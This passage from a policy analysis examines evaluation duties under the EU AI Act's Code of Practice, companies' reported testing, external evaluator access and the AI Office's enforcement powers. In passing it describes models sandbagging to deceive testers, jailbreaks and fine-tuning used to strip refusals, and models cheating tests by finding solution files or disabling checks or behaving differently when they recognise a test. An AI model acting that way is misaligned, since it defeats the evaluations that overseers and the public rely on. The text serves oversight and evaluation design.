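Civil society groups took the opposite view. The think tank interface (2025) called stringent third-party assessments vital to ensuring the integrity of companies' safety processes and protecting citizens' rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought the third draft had weakened the Code's safeguards overall, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from external assessment.

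The companies had a good legal point, since the Act does not require outside testing. But the Code is only one way to comply, and a company that prefers to test without outsiders can try to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. The point about disadvantage mattered more in practice, because a voluntary code needs signatories and, according to Slaughter and May, several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft.

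The final Code requires external evaluation, with two exemptions. A company that tests its own model has a commercial reason to stop looking for problems once the results are good enough for release. The shortage of assessors is a reason to excuse companies that cannot find one, but not every company. The Code does not create an approval procedure, because the company's report is not due until the day of release.

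### What the tests must cover

The evaluation duties are in Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company must always analyse four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems
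- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The position paper had asked the experts to take manipulation off this list, because it depends on how people use a finished product and is hard to measure in the model alone, but the experts kept it. A company must also look for other systemic risks its model might pose, for example to fundamental rights or public health.

For each risk, the company must study the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (such as the tools and computing power available to it) and its effects on people. The Code lists suitable methods but prescribes none. They include benchmarks, adversarial testing and human uplift studies. The list also includes model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it, and proxy evaluations, which use harmless stand-ins for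 classified material.

Some of the testing must be open-ended. A benchmark measures only what its designers thought of in advance. In an open-ended test, an expert might spend a week trying to break into a practice network with the model's help and discover that the model is unusually good at writing deceptive emails to staff. The company could then design a test specifically for that ability.

### Rigour

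Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose that a model solves 30 of 50 hacking puzzles.

Internal validity means that the 60% is accurate for this test. The figure would be inaccurate if solutions to ten of the puzzles were in the training data, or if a software fault stopped the model halfway through others. The company can show internal validity by using enough tasks, repeating the test under different conditions and reading the transcripts.

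External validity means that the result is a good guide to what would happen outside the test. If the puzzles use small networks that nobody defends, the model might do worse against a bank with a security team. The company can document such differences and vary the test environment.

Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can show this through an independent repetition of the evaluation, or by securely giving the AI Office the materials needed to repeat it.

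The second draft had a fourth criterion, portability, which meant that other teams could easily run the same evaluation on other models. The final Code does not require it separately. This makes comparison harder, because a test can be valid and reproducible for one company's model but unusable on a competitor's. Portability was the criterion closest to the "standardised protocols" that Article 55 requires.

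### Elicitation

The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so testers might give the model more computing time, better tools or better instructions, or fine-tune it for the task.

The Code requires evaluations to match both what realistic misusers could achieve and how people will use the model. If the company plans to sell it as part of a programming assistant that can run code, the evaluation must give the model comparable tools.

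Elicitation must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The Code does not specify how to detect this, so a company can only use the best techniques it can find and allow for the possibility that they failed.

### Tests of safeguards under attack

A model may be able to do something dangerous but refuse to do it. If a company's case for release depends on such refusals, or on filters that block harmful answers, the company must have testers try to defeat them. The testers might use jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, or fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

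The more the case for releasing a model depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test of that safeguard must be. Testers must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has already bypassed it, and how likely it is to become less effective later. Fine-tuning matters most for a model that anyone can download, because the company cannot withdraw the model once someone has fine-tuned it to stop refusing requests.

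### Evaluators, time and access

An evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A team testing for cyber offence, for example, would need expertise in both language models and hacking. Companies had objected to prescribed qualifications such as a PhD. The final Code still lists a PhD, but only as one example of a suitable qualification. It also accepts equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in the field.

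The team needs enough staff, computing power and engineering support. It also needs suitable access to the model, which may include its written reasoning, its internal calculations and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Without that version, testers may be unable to tell whether a model cannot write an attack program or refuses to.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example for most evaluations, so a shorter evaluation is not automatically a breach, and some evaluations may need longer. But a company that allowed five days for a new and complicated test would need a good explanation.

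External evaluators carry out tests under the same rules, in addition to the company's own team. They must have expertise in both the risk and model evaluation, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. They must also be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management. The definition does not expressly prohibit paying them a fee, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one company would be unlikely to qualify.

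A company can do without external evaluators for a given risk in only two cases:

1. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.
2. The company searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and still could not appoint a qualified one.

In the second case, the company must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This gives it some reason to search seriously. But it could offer such a low fee or such restrictive terms that no qualified evaluator accepts. The AI Office would then have to judge whether the search was genuine.

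After release, the company must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The evaluators may publish their findings, and the company cannot normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

### Lighter tests during a model's life

A full evaluation is too slow to repeat every week, so the Code also requires lighter tests at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies. A trigger point might be a date, a stage of development, a certain amount of training computation or a plan to give more people access. The tests may be fully automated and do not have to meet the standards of Appendix 3.

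These quick evaluations are meant to give the company early warning. If a model's score on a quick hacking benchmark jumps from 35% to 60% between two trigger points, the company may have to look more closely or begin a full assessment. The Code sets no minimum frequency, so a company that picked widely spaced trigger points could miss the jump.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code reduces the burden for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed, called the safe reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well enough to make the comparison, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

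The new model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- On suitable light benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model in general ability and in abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences.
- Nothing else known about the new model suggests a material increase in risk.

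This route is sensible for a small, cheap version of a model that the company has already tested thoroughly. It saves evaluators' time for models that are actually new. But it has two weaknesses.

First, models released before July 2025 can serve as references even if nobody assessed them under the Code. The condition about other reasonable grounds is then the main protection. Second, the company may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk. The text does not clearly prevent a company from using each model as the reference for the next, although the company would have to add a safety margin for uncertainty each time. If five successive models each scored two points higher than the one before, the fifth would score ten points above the original.

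If a reference model loses its status, for example because of a serious incident, the company has six months to find another one or carry out everything it had skipped.

### A worked case: cyber offence

Suppose a signatory is training a model that will be much better at programming than its last one. The company and its test results are fictional, but the time limits come from the Code.

The company first has to describe a scenario for how the harm might happen. It chooses one in which a small criminal group without expert hackers uses the model to break into hospital networks, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. Because of this choice, the testers must get at least as much out of the model as such a group could.

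**Tier.** The company must divide the risk into measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It starts with a tier from *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model reaches this tier if it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this definition. The company's previous model already reached this tier, so the company adds a second one for challenges that take 40 hours.

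The company records both tiers in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. Under the Framework, the company will release a model in the second tier only with filters that withstand attack, monitoring for criminal use, and identity checks for users who want advanced help with hacking. METR's example has similar safeguards, but METR warns that they may not be sufficient.

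**Evaluation.** The company's team gives the model 60 challenges from the second tier. With ordinary settings, it solves 15 of them (25%). With hacking tools, more computing time and no refusals, it solves 24 (40%). External evaluators write better instructions and raise the result to 27 (45%).

**Safety margin.** The result is below the 50% limit, but 60 challenges are a small sample. By the usual formula, the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 58%, so the true rate could already be above the limit. The testers may also have missed some of the model's ability, and the model may improve after release. The Code requires a margin for such uncertainties but does not specify its size. The company adds ten percentage points, gets 55%, and treats the model as having reached the second tier. A margin of three points would have left the model below the tier, but the company would have struggled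 to justify a margin so much smaller than the sampling error.

The company may not release the model until it considers the risk acceptable. It adds the safeguards and begins another round of assessment. Testers make 200 attempts to get the model's help with an attack, and 30 succeed. After the company improves its filters, four of 200 succeed.

Whether 2% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

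1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The filters alone would therefore not stop a patient criminal. The company argues that its identity checks and monitoring would identify such a user after a few attempts. It must support this claim with evidence, but the Code gives no figure for deciding whether the claim holds.

**Model Report.** The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must justify why the risk is acceptable, describe the safety margin, and state under what conditions the justification would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, it must describe how the testers ran and scored it and how they elicited the model's abilities, and include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs. The company attaches the external evaluators' report if one is available and confidentiality allows, and explains why it chose those evaluators.

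The timetable below counts weeks from the day the company notifies the Commission that the model will have systemic risk, and ignores public holidays.

| Week | What the company does | What the Code provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notifies the Commission and opens a call for external evaluators | A call open for 20 business days is an example of an early search |
| 4 | Confirms its Framework | Due within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release |
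| 5 | Gives the AI Office the full Framework | Due within five business days of confirmation |
| 5–8 | Carries out the first full evaluation | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations |
| 9–10 | Adds safeguards | No time limit |
| 11–14 | Assesses the model again | The same guidance on time applies |
| 16 | Releases the model and submits the Model Report | Due by release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report |
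| 42 | Updates the Model Report | Due at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |

Some events require an earlier update. If letting the model run programs on remote computers would materially change what it can do, the company must finish a new assessment and update the report before users get the feature. It may also have to update the report if researchers publish a much better way to test hacking ability. If the company learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it must send the AI Office a first report within five days, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

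### Fixed rules and expert judgement

| Subject | What the Code fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four risks that every company must analyse | Which other risks matter, and how the harm might happen |
| Tests | Open-ended testing and, where release depends on them, tests of safeguards | Which tests to use, how difficult they are and how many tasks they contain |
| Evaluators | A qualified internal team and, unless an exemption applies, external evaluators | Who is qualified, and how many evaluators are enough |
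| Time | Deadlines for the Framework, Model Report and incident reports | Whether an evaluation needs more or less than 20 business days |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable tiers for the four named risks, a safety margin and written reasons | Where each tier begins, how large the margin is and whether to release the model |
| Records | The contents of the Model Report, and technical documentation kept for at least ten years | How much detail is proportionate to the risk |

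The Code lets each company choose its own tier. Two companies could therefore score 45% on the same test and reach opposite decisions, because one set its tier at 40-hour challenges and the other at 80-hour challenges. Both could be following the Code if they gave good reasons. The experts had reason to leave this choice open, since a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, but this means companies set their own pass marks.

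The Code allows the company to update its Framework, so it can move the tier after it has seen the results. It must then record what it changed and why, and show the AI Office the new version within five business days. The AI Office would still have to notice an unjustified change and be able to explain why the old tier was better.

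## Do the evaluations that companies run meet these requirements?

As far as the public record shows, companies' evaluations only partly meet these requirements. The leading companies run specialised tests for most of the Code's four named risks and describe how they bring out their models' abilities. But by June 2026 none had reported a controlled trial of how much its latest flagship model would help people do harm. The few that disclosed how long outside evaluators had access reported less than the Code's guideline of 20 business days.

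Companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot fully check compliance and rely mainly on system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models. A test missing from a system card may still appear in a Model Report.

### Public benchmarks

Companies often publish their models' scores on well-known public benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether such benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists. They chose five that large AI companies commonly use and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects.

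The researchers sorted the questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they chose because it agreed best with experts who had labelled 597 of the questions by hand. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The table gives some of the results. One question can count in several rows.

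| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making up facts (hallucination) | More than 104,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Unreliable performance | About 36,000 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
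| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Some of the large numbers are misleading. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions, which were counted because a wrong answer might be invented. But the model might also give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. The researchers also calculated that 88.2% of all questions bear on harmful manipulation, but nearly all of these concern hallucination and bias. Only 0.3% of the questions test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly. The shares for the other risks were 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control.

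The check against experts is weak for rare subjects. If the model's counts are right, a sample of 597 questions would probably contain none about chemical or biological weapons, so it is little help in judging how well the model recognises them. The overall finding still holds, because even if the model had missed 99 out of every 100 such questions, they would make up less than 1% of the total.

The study's choice of benchmarks is a larger limitation. The study left out specialised tests, including SecureBio's biology tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic were already using, and it could not cover confidential ones. Written questions are also a poor way to find out whether a model would copy itself to another computer, so Prandi and colleagues recommend interactive tests in simulated environments. Their study shows that a company could not satisfy the Code with popular public benchmarks alone,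 but it does not show that companies lack better tests.

### What system cards report

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers many of those better tests. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared nine companies using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the duties, and several of the companies have released newer models since.

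| Company and model | Signed the Safety and Security Chapter? | Chemical and biological | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
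| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deception and sycophancy only | Deception and sycophancy only |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | No | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Whether a company signed the Code is a poor predictor of how much testing it reports. Meta refused to sign but describes far more testing than xAI, which signed the chapter, or Mistral, which signed the whole Code. The public documents for Mistral Large 3 contain none of the evidence that the Code calls for if it is a systemic-risk model. OpenAI's gap is narrower, but the Code always requires signatories to analyse harmful manipulation, so OpenAI did not follow that part of the Code unless it included the analysis in its Model Report.

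The companies' own tests come much closer to meeting the Code's demands than public benchmarks do. Anthropic asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to probe what help Claude Opus 4.7 could give with known weapons. They found it good at combining published research but weak at new approaches and overconfident about what would work. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for such weapons, and applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Meta likewise treated Muse Spark as high-risk before safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. Both decisions fit the Code's requirement to allow for uncertainty.

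Older cybersecurity tests have become too easy. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the hacking puzzles in one set with one attempt at each, and GPT-5.5 also reached the top of OpenAI's range of such puzzles. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore added harder tests, including simulated attacks on whole networks, which resemble real attacks more closely and so have better external validity.

None of the nine companies reported a controlled human uplift trial for its model in the table. Anthropic had run one for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6. An outside laboratory had also tested whether several language models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with practical biology more than the internet alone did. Google used human participants to study manipulation by Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the measure with the largest effect, participants' odds of changing a belief were 3.6 times as high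 as in a comparison without AI.

The Code does not require uplift trials, but without one, a company has to guess how well a high score on a written test predicts what a novice could do in a laboratory. A trial of an older model helps only if the new model is no more capable.

Some decisions also rest on judgements that nobody else can repeat. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 could not automate AI research partly because the officer responsible for its safety policy thought the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. The officer based this view on talking to staff and observing their work. Such a judgement may be more informative than a test that has become too easy for the model, but on its own it does not meet the Code's standard of reproducibility. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models' abilities were improving, which others could check more easily if they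 had the data.

### Elicitation

Companies are reporting more about elicitation. Three of eight companies described any of their methods in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition, and five of nine did by summer 2026. Meta reported nothing for Llama 4, but for Muse Spark it described using tools, repeated attempts and versions without refusals. xAI described only one technique, testing versions without safeguards.

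The companies' results are still hard to compare, partly because they allow different numbers of attempts. On hacking puzzles, Anthropic reported the success rate for a single attempt, OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if one of 12 attempts succeeded, and Meta reported results for up to 30 attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is:

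- 10% in one attempt
- 1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72% in 12 attempts
- 1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96% in 30 attempts

The right number of attempts depends on the threat. A criminal who can check automatically whether an attack program works may try hundreds of times, whereas one who has a single chance to deceive a bank employee cannot. The Code's requirement to match what realistic misusers could do therefore applies to the number of attempts as well as the tools.

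Companies also differ in which version they test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the version that had gone through their final safety evaluations. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final evaluations but documented the changes. Even a precise result may not hold for the released model if the changes affected the ability that was tested.

### What external evaluators can see

The Code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not define it precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the Code's terms.

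| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs and outputs, including written reasoning and versions without refusals | An outline of the training data, safeguards and internal results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning and the probability of each piece of output text | Also detailed evaluation methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
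| 3 | Also full access to the model's internal calculations | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The researchers found that evaluators usually work only with a model's inputs and outputs, receive little information they can verify, and have days rather than weeks to do the work. External evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short even for level 1.

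Evaluators with so little access can miss dangerous capabilities. A model may refuse a task it could do, or have an ability that ordinary questions do not reveal but a little fine-tuning would. It may also underperform on purpose, which evaluators can sometimes detect by examining its internal calculations. Evaluators given only a few weeks can run existing tests but usually lack time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

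Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer 1% of the time, an evaluator who asks 50 times has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of never seeing it. An evaluator with level 2 access could calculate the probability of that answer directly.

The match between these levels and the Code's terms is open to dispute. Charnock and colleagues based it on public information and their own reading of the Code. Their evidence that level 2 is the state of the art comes from separate features that companies offered at different times, some of them years ago, rather than from one company that offered them all, so a provider could argue that the full package has never been tried. However, the Code separately requires state-of-the-art elicitation and names fine-tuning as one method, so refusing fine-tuning for a model that may be dangerous would be hard to justify.

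Newer figures show only limited progress. OpenAI and Google told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an evaluator before release was two to three weeks. That is at most 15 business days, and the Code's guideline is 20 business days. Google's maximum fell from the three to five weeks that the Institute's previous edition reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In that edition, xAI claimed to have given more than five weeks for Grok 4 but did not name the evaluators.

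External testing also leaves out some risks. Of the nine companies, only Google reported outside tests of all four named risks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the index lists the UK AI Security Institute, which tested hacking and misaligned behaviour, but no outside evaluator for biological weapons or manipulation. Anthropic might qualify for an exemption if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, but its public documents do not establish whether it qualifies.

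### Security, cost and time

Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model may learn how to remove its safeguards, and the probabilities of its outputs can reveal details of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies might pass on one company's methods to another. OpenAI keeps pre-release results under a confidentiality agreement, and evaluators need its approval to publish them. OpenAI says that some evaluators, including government institutes, prefer to keep their full findings private.

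Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, records of what each visitor does, and inspections on company premises. A company can also offer fine-tuning through an online interface, so that the model never leaves its servers. These answers are convincing for level 2 but weaker for level 3, because outside evaluators have not yet tried such access on closed models and some of the privacy technology is slow and cumbersome. Confidentiality agreements can also give a company influence over what the public learns, if they let it approve what evaluators publish.

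Giving evaluators more access also takes up staff time at the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with evaluators and use standard terms so that they don't have to negotiate each time. This would reduce the work, but engineers would still have to set up the access and keep it running.

The objection about time is harder to answer. Giving evaluators twenty business days can delay a release, and if the company keeps improving the model meanwhile, they may finish testing a version that nobody will use. To avoid this, evaluators could start with an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. OpenAI gave evaluators both early versions and release candidates of GPT-5.5, so this approach is feasible.

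### Who counts as independent

Evaluators also have to be independent, which is difficult to judge from public information. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. It listed the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and METR as having no financial ties to it. The list did not include Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, which all tested GPT-5.5. Google also pays evaluators for their time and says it checks their independence first. Anthropic and Meta did not say whether their evaluators had financial ties to them.

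In June 2026, the European Commission invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on the qualifications and independence that external evaluators should have. It sought people who had experience with high-quality model evaluations or had done influential work on how to govern them. All the evaluations described above took place before July, so the companies chose their evaluators without the workshop's results.

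If the AI Office treated every paid evaluator as dependent, companies would have to rely on government institutes and the few non-profits that work without a fee. More companies could then claim that they had searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Limiting the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one company would address the conflict of interest more directly.

### A common method for automated tests

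Governments have begun to agree on how to run the simpler evaluations. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, published best practice for tests that a computer scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends that they first define what they want to measure, then check that the test measures it and is neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

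For elicitation, the document recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. With 200 questions about virology, an evaluator might use:

1. 4 questions to explore how the model responds
2. 150 questions to try out different instructions and settings
3. 46 questions for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at until the method is fixed

This prevents evaluators from adjusting their method to suit the questions that count, but it makes the result less precise. If the model answers half the final questions correctly, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 46 questions, compared with 7 if all 200 counted. The network therefore treats its proportions as a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in each set matters more. It also recommends that evaluators always report such margins, which the Code does not strictly require.

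The document offers a practical way to make testing both standardised and state-of-the-art, as Article 55 requires. Evaluators should score every model's answers the same way, but they may vary the instructions between models when the aim is to find out what each can do. Two companies could then share a marking scheme for virology questions while each uses the elicitation methods that work best for its own model.

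However, the document is not binding, and it leaves out the most demanding work, including adversarial testing, propensities, human uplift studies and most questions about models that act on their own. It also does not settle which steps evaluators with small budgets should prioritise. A company could follow it fully and still have no agreed method for testing whether its model can break into a network.

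### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Models can get a high score without doing the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may look up the answers online, find a solution file that testers left behind, or disable the check that would mark their work as wrong. This damages internal validity because the score no longer measures the intended ability. Evaluators can cut off internet access where the task does not need it and search the records of each run for signs of cheating.

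A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The network treats this as a threat to external validity, since the clues that reveal a test are unlikely to appear in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research raised this problem in 2025 about its own tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone, but this might have been partly because it recognised the tests. If so, the low rate of deception is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

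Companies and evaluators have started to check whether models recognise tests. Google's staff read records of Gemini's tests for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it changed key features of the test environment to see which affected the results. Neither method is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and researchers do not yet know how to measure this reliably.

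Testers can also make the opposite mistake and tell a model that its environment is simulated when a faulty setting has connected it to real systems. The test then differs from the one they documented, so they cannot interpret the score as planned. The model's actions may still be informative, particularly if it saw signs that the systems were real and carried on. But they do not show what the model would have done if the testers had told it the truth. To measure the effect of calling the environment a simulation, the testers would have to repeat the task in a properly isolated environment, with and without that claim.

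## How can the AI Office check a company's evaluations?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand a company's test records, test its model, require changes and fine it. In the first four months, the Office apparently used only its power to demand information. If it tests a model, its staff and outside experts will have to choose the method, because EU law prescribes the procedure but not the tests.

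### Requests for information and structured dialogue

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission describes them as a "first tool of choice", and the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that they may intensify now that formal powers exist. These talks work only if companies cooperate. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

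If talks are not enough, the AI Office can request information under Article 91 of the Act. Suppose the company whose model solved 27 of 60 hacking challenges had added a safety margin of only three percentage points, which kept the result below its 50% limit, and had released the model without the extra safeguards. Its Model Report might contain only a few sample outputs. The AI Office could ask for the records of all 60 challenges and check whether the model failed some of them only because the testers' software crashed.

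A company that gives false or incomplete information risks a fine. If it doesn't answer at all, the Commission can send a further request, and after that the company risks a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Before asking for access to the model, the AI Office can choose to open a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. In the hacking example, the company might agree to rerun the challenges that crashed, which could make an official evaluation unnecessary.

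### The AI Office's own evaluation

The EU AI Act's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for either of two reasons, after consulting the AI Board:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel

Under Article 90, the Panel can issue a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The words "in particular" mean that the AI Office can also investigate a risk without an alert. The Office does not have to request documents first, which could save weeks in an emergency.

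Before August 2026, the Commission needed a company's consent to get access to its model. OpenAI gave it access to a new model in spring 2026, but the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried officials. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

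### Required measures and fines

If the AI Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 allows it to require the company to comply with the Act or reduce the risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue, such as adding missing safeguards within a month. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and take no further action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to the way companies settle EU competition cases.

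Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

A company can be fined for refusing to provide information or access even if its model turns out to be safe (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Without this rule, a company with a bad test result could protect itself by refusing the AI Office access.

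### How a company must give access

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* contains the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers took effect.

When the Commission requests access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set a minimum speed, so that slow responses don't hold up the tests. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, access may include:

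- an online interface for sending questions to the model
- the source code
- the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training
- the computers that run the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running

The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have. This is far more than outside evaluators usually get, and it includes the highest of the three access levels described by Charnock and colleagues. The access must still suit the purpose. An online interface may be enough to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, while investigating whether it deliberately underperforms may require access to its weights.

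The company must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, such as a low cap on questions per hour. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise, the company could train its next model on the questions.

### How the Commission chooses experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to conduct an evaluation. It may select them through a public procurement procedure or an open call, which can also produce a standing list for later use. It may also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. That would be quick, but the same people could then raise an alert about a model and test whether it was justified. The Commission could avoid this by choosing members who had not worked on the alert.

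When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with the company or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert. A strict ban would be hard to apply, because many of the most experienced people have probably worked for a provider.

Experts must declare their interests and protect confidential information. The company can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the person does not meet the criteria.

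### The company's procedural rights

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence in annexes. The company may see every document cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers and experts may normally see the unredacted file.

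The minimum period of 21 days is normally too short for a company to repeat a disputed evaluation, because most evaluations take at least four weeks under the Code's guideline. The company can ask for more time, but the Commission may refuse if a delay would harm the investigation.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting any time the case is before the Court of Justice.

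In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. If there is a risk of serious harm and initial evidence of a breach, it can stop a company from making a model available.

### No prescribed test method

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation names a benchmark or sets a minimum number of tasks, a number of attempts or a standard for elicitation. Article 55's requirement for standardised, state-of-the-art evaluation binds providers, not the AI Office.

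This freedom lets the AI Office adopt a better test without waiting for new legislation, and companies cannot prepare for questions they haven't seen. But the freedom also makes the results harder to compare and easier to dispute.

In the hacking example, suppose the company gave its model three attempts at each challenge. The AI Office's experts allow 12, and the model solves 36 of the 60 challenges (60%). This result is strong evidence that the model needs the extra safeguards. It does not by itself prove that the company's evaluation broke Article 55, because three attempts may have been a reasonable choice for the threat the company was studying. The AI Office would have to explain why a state-of-the-art evaluation needed more than three attempts.

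A published protocol would make such disputes easier to settle. The AI Office could describe how it chooses the number of attempts and calculates uncertainty, and still keep the questions secret. It could start from the best practices of the international network of government AI institutes, though these cover only the simpler automated tests.

### The July 2026 incident

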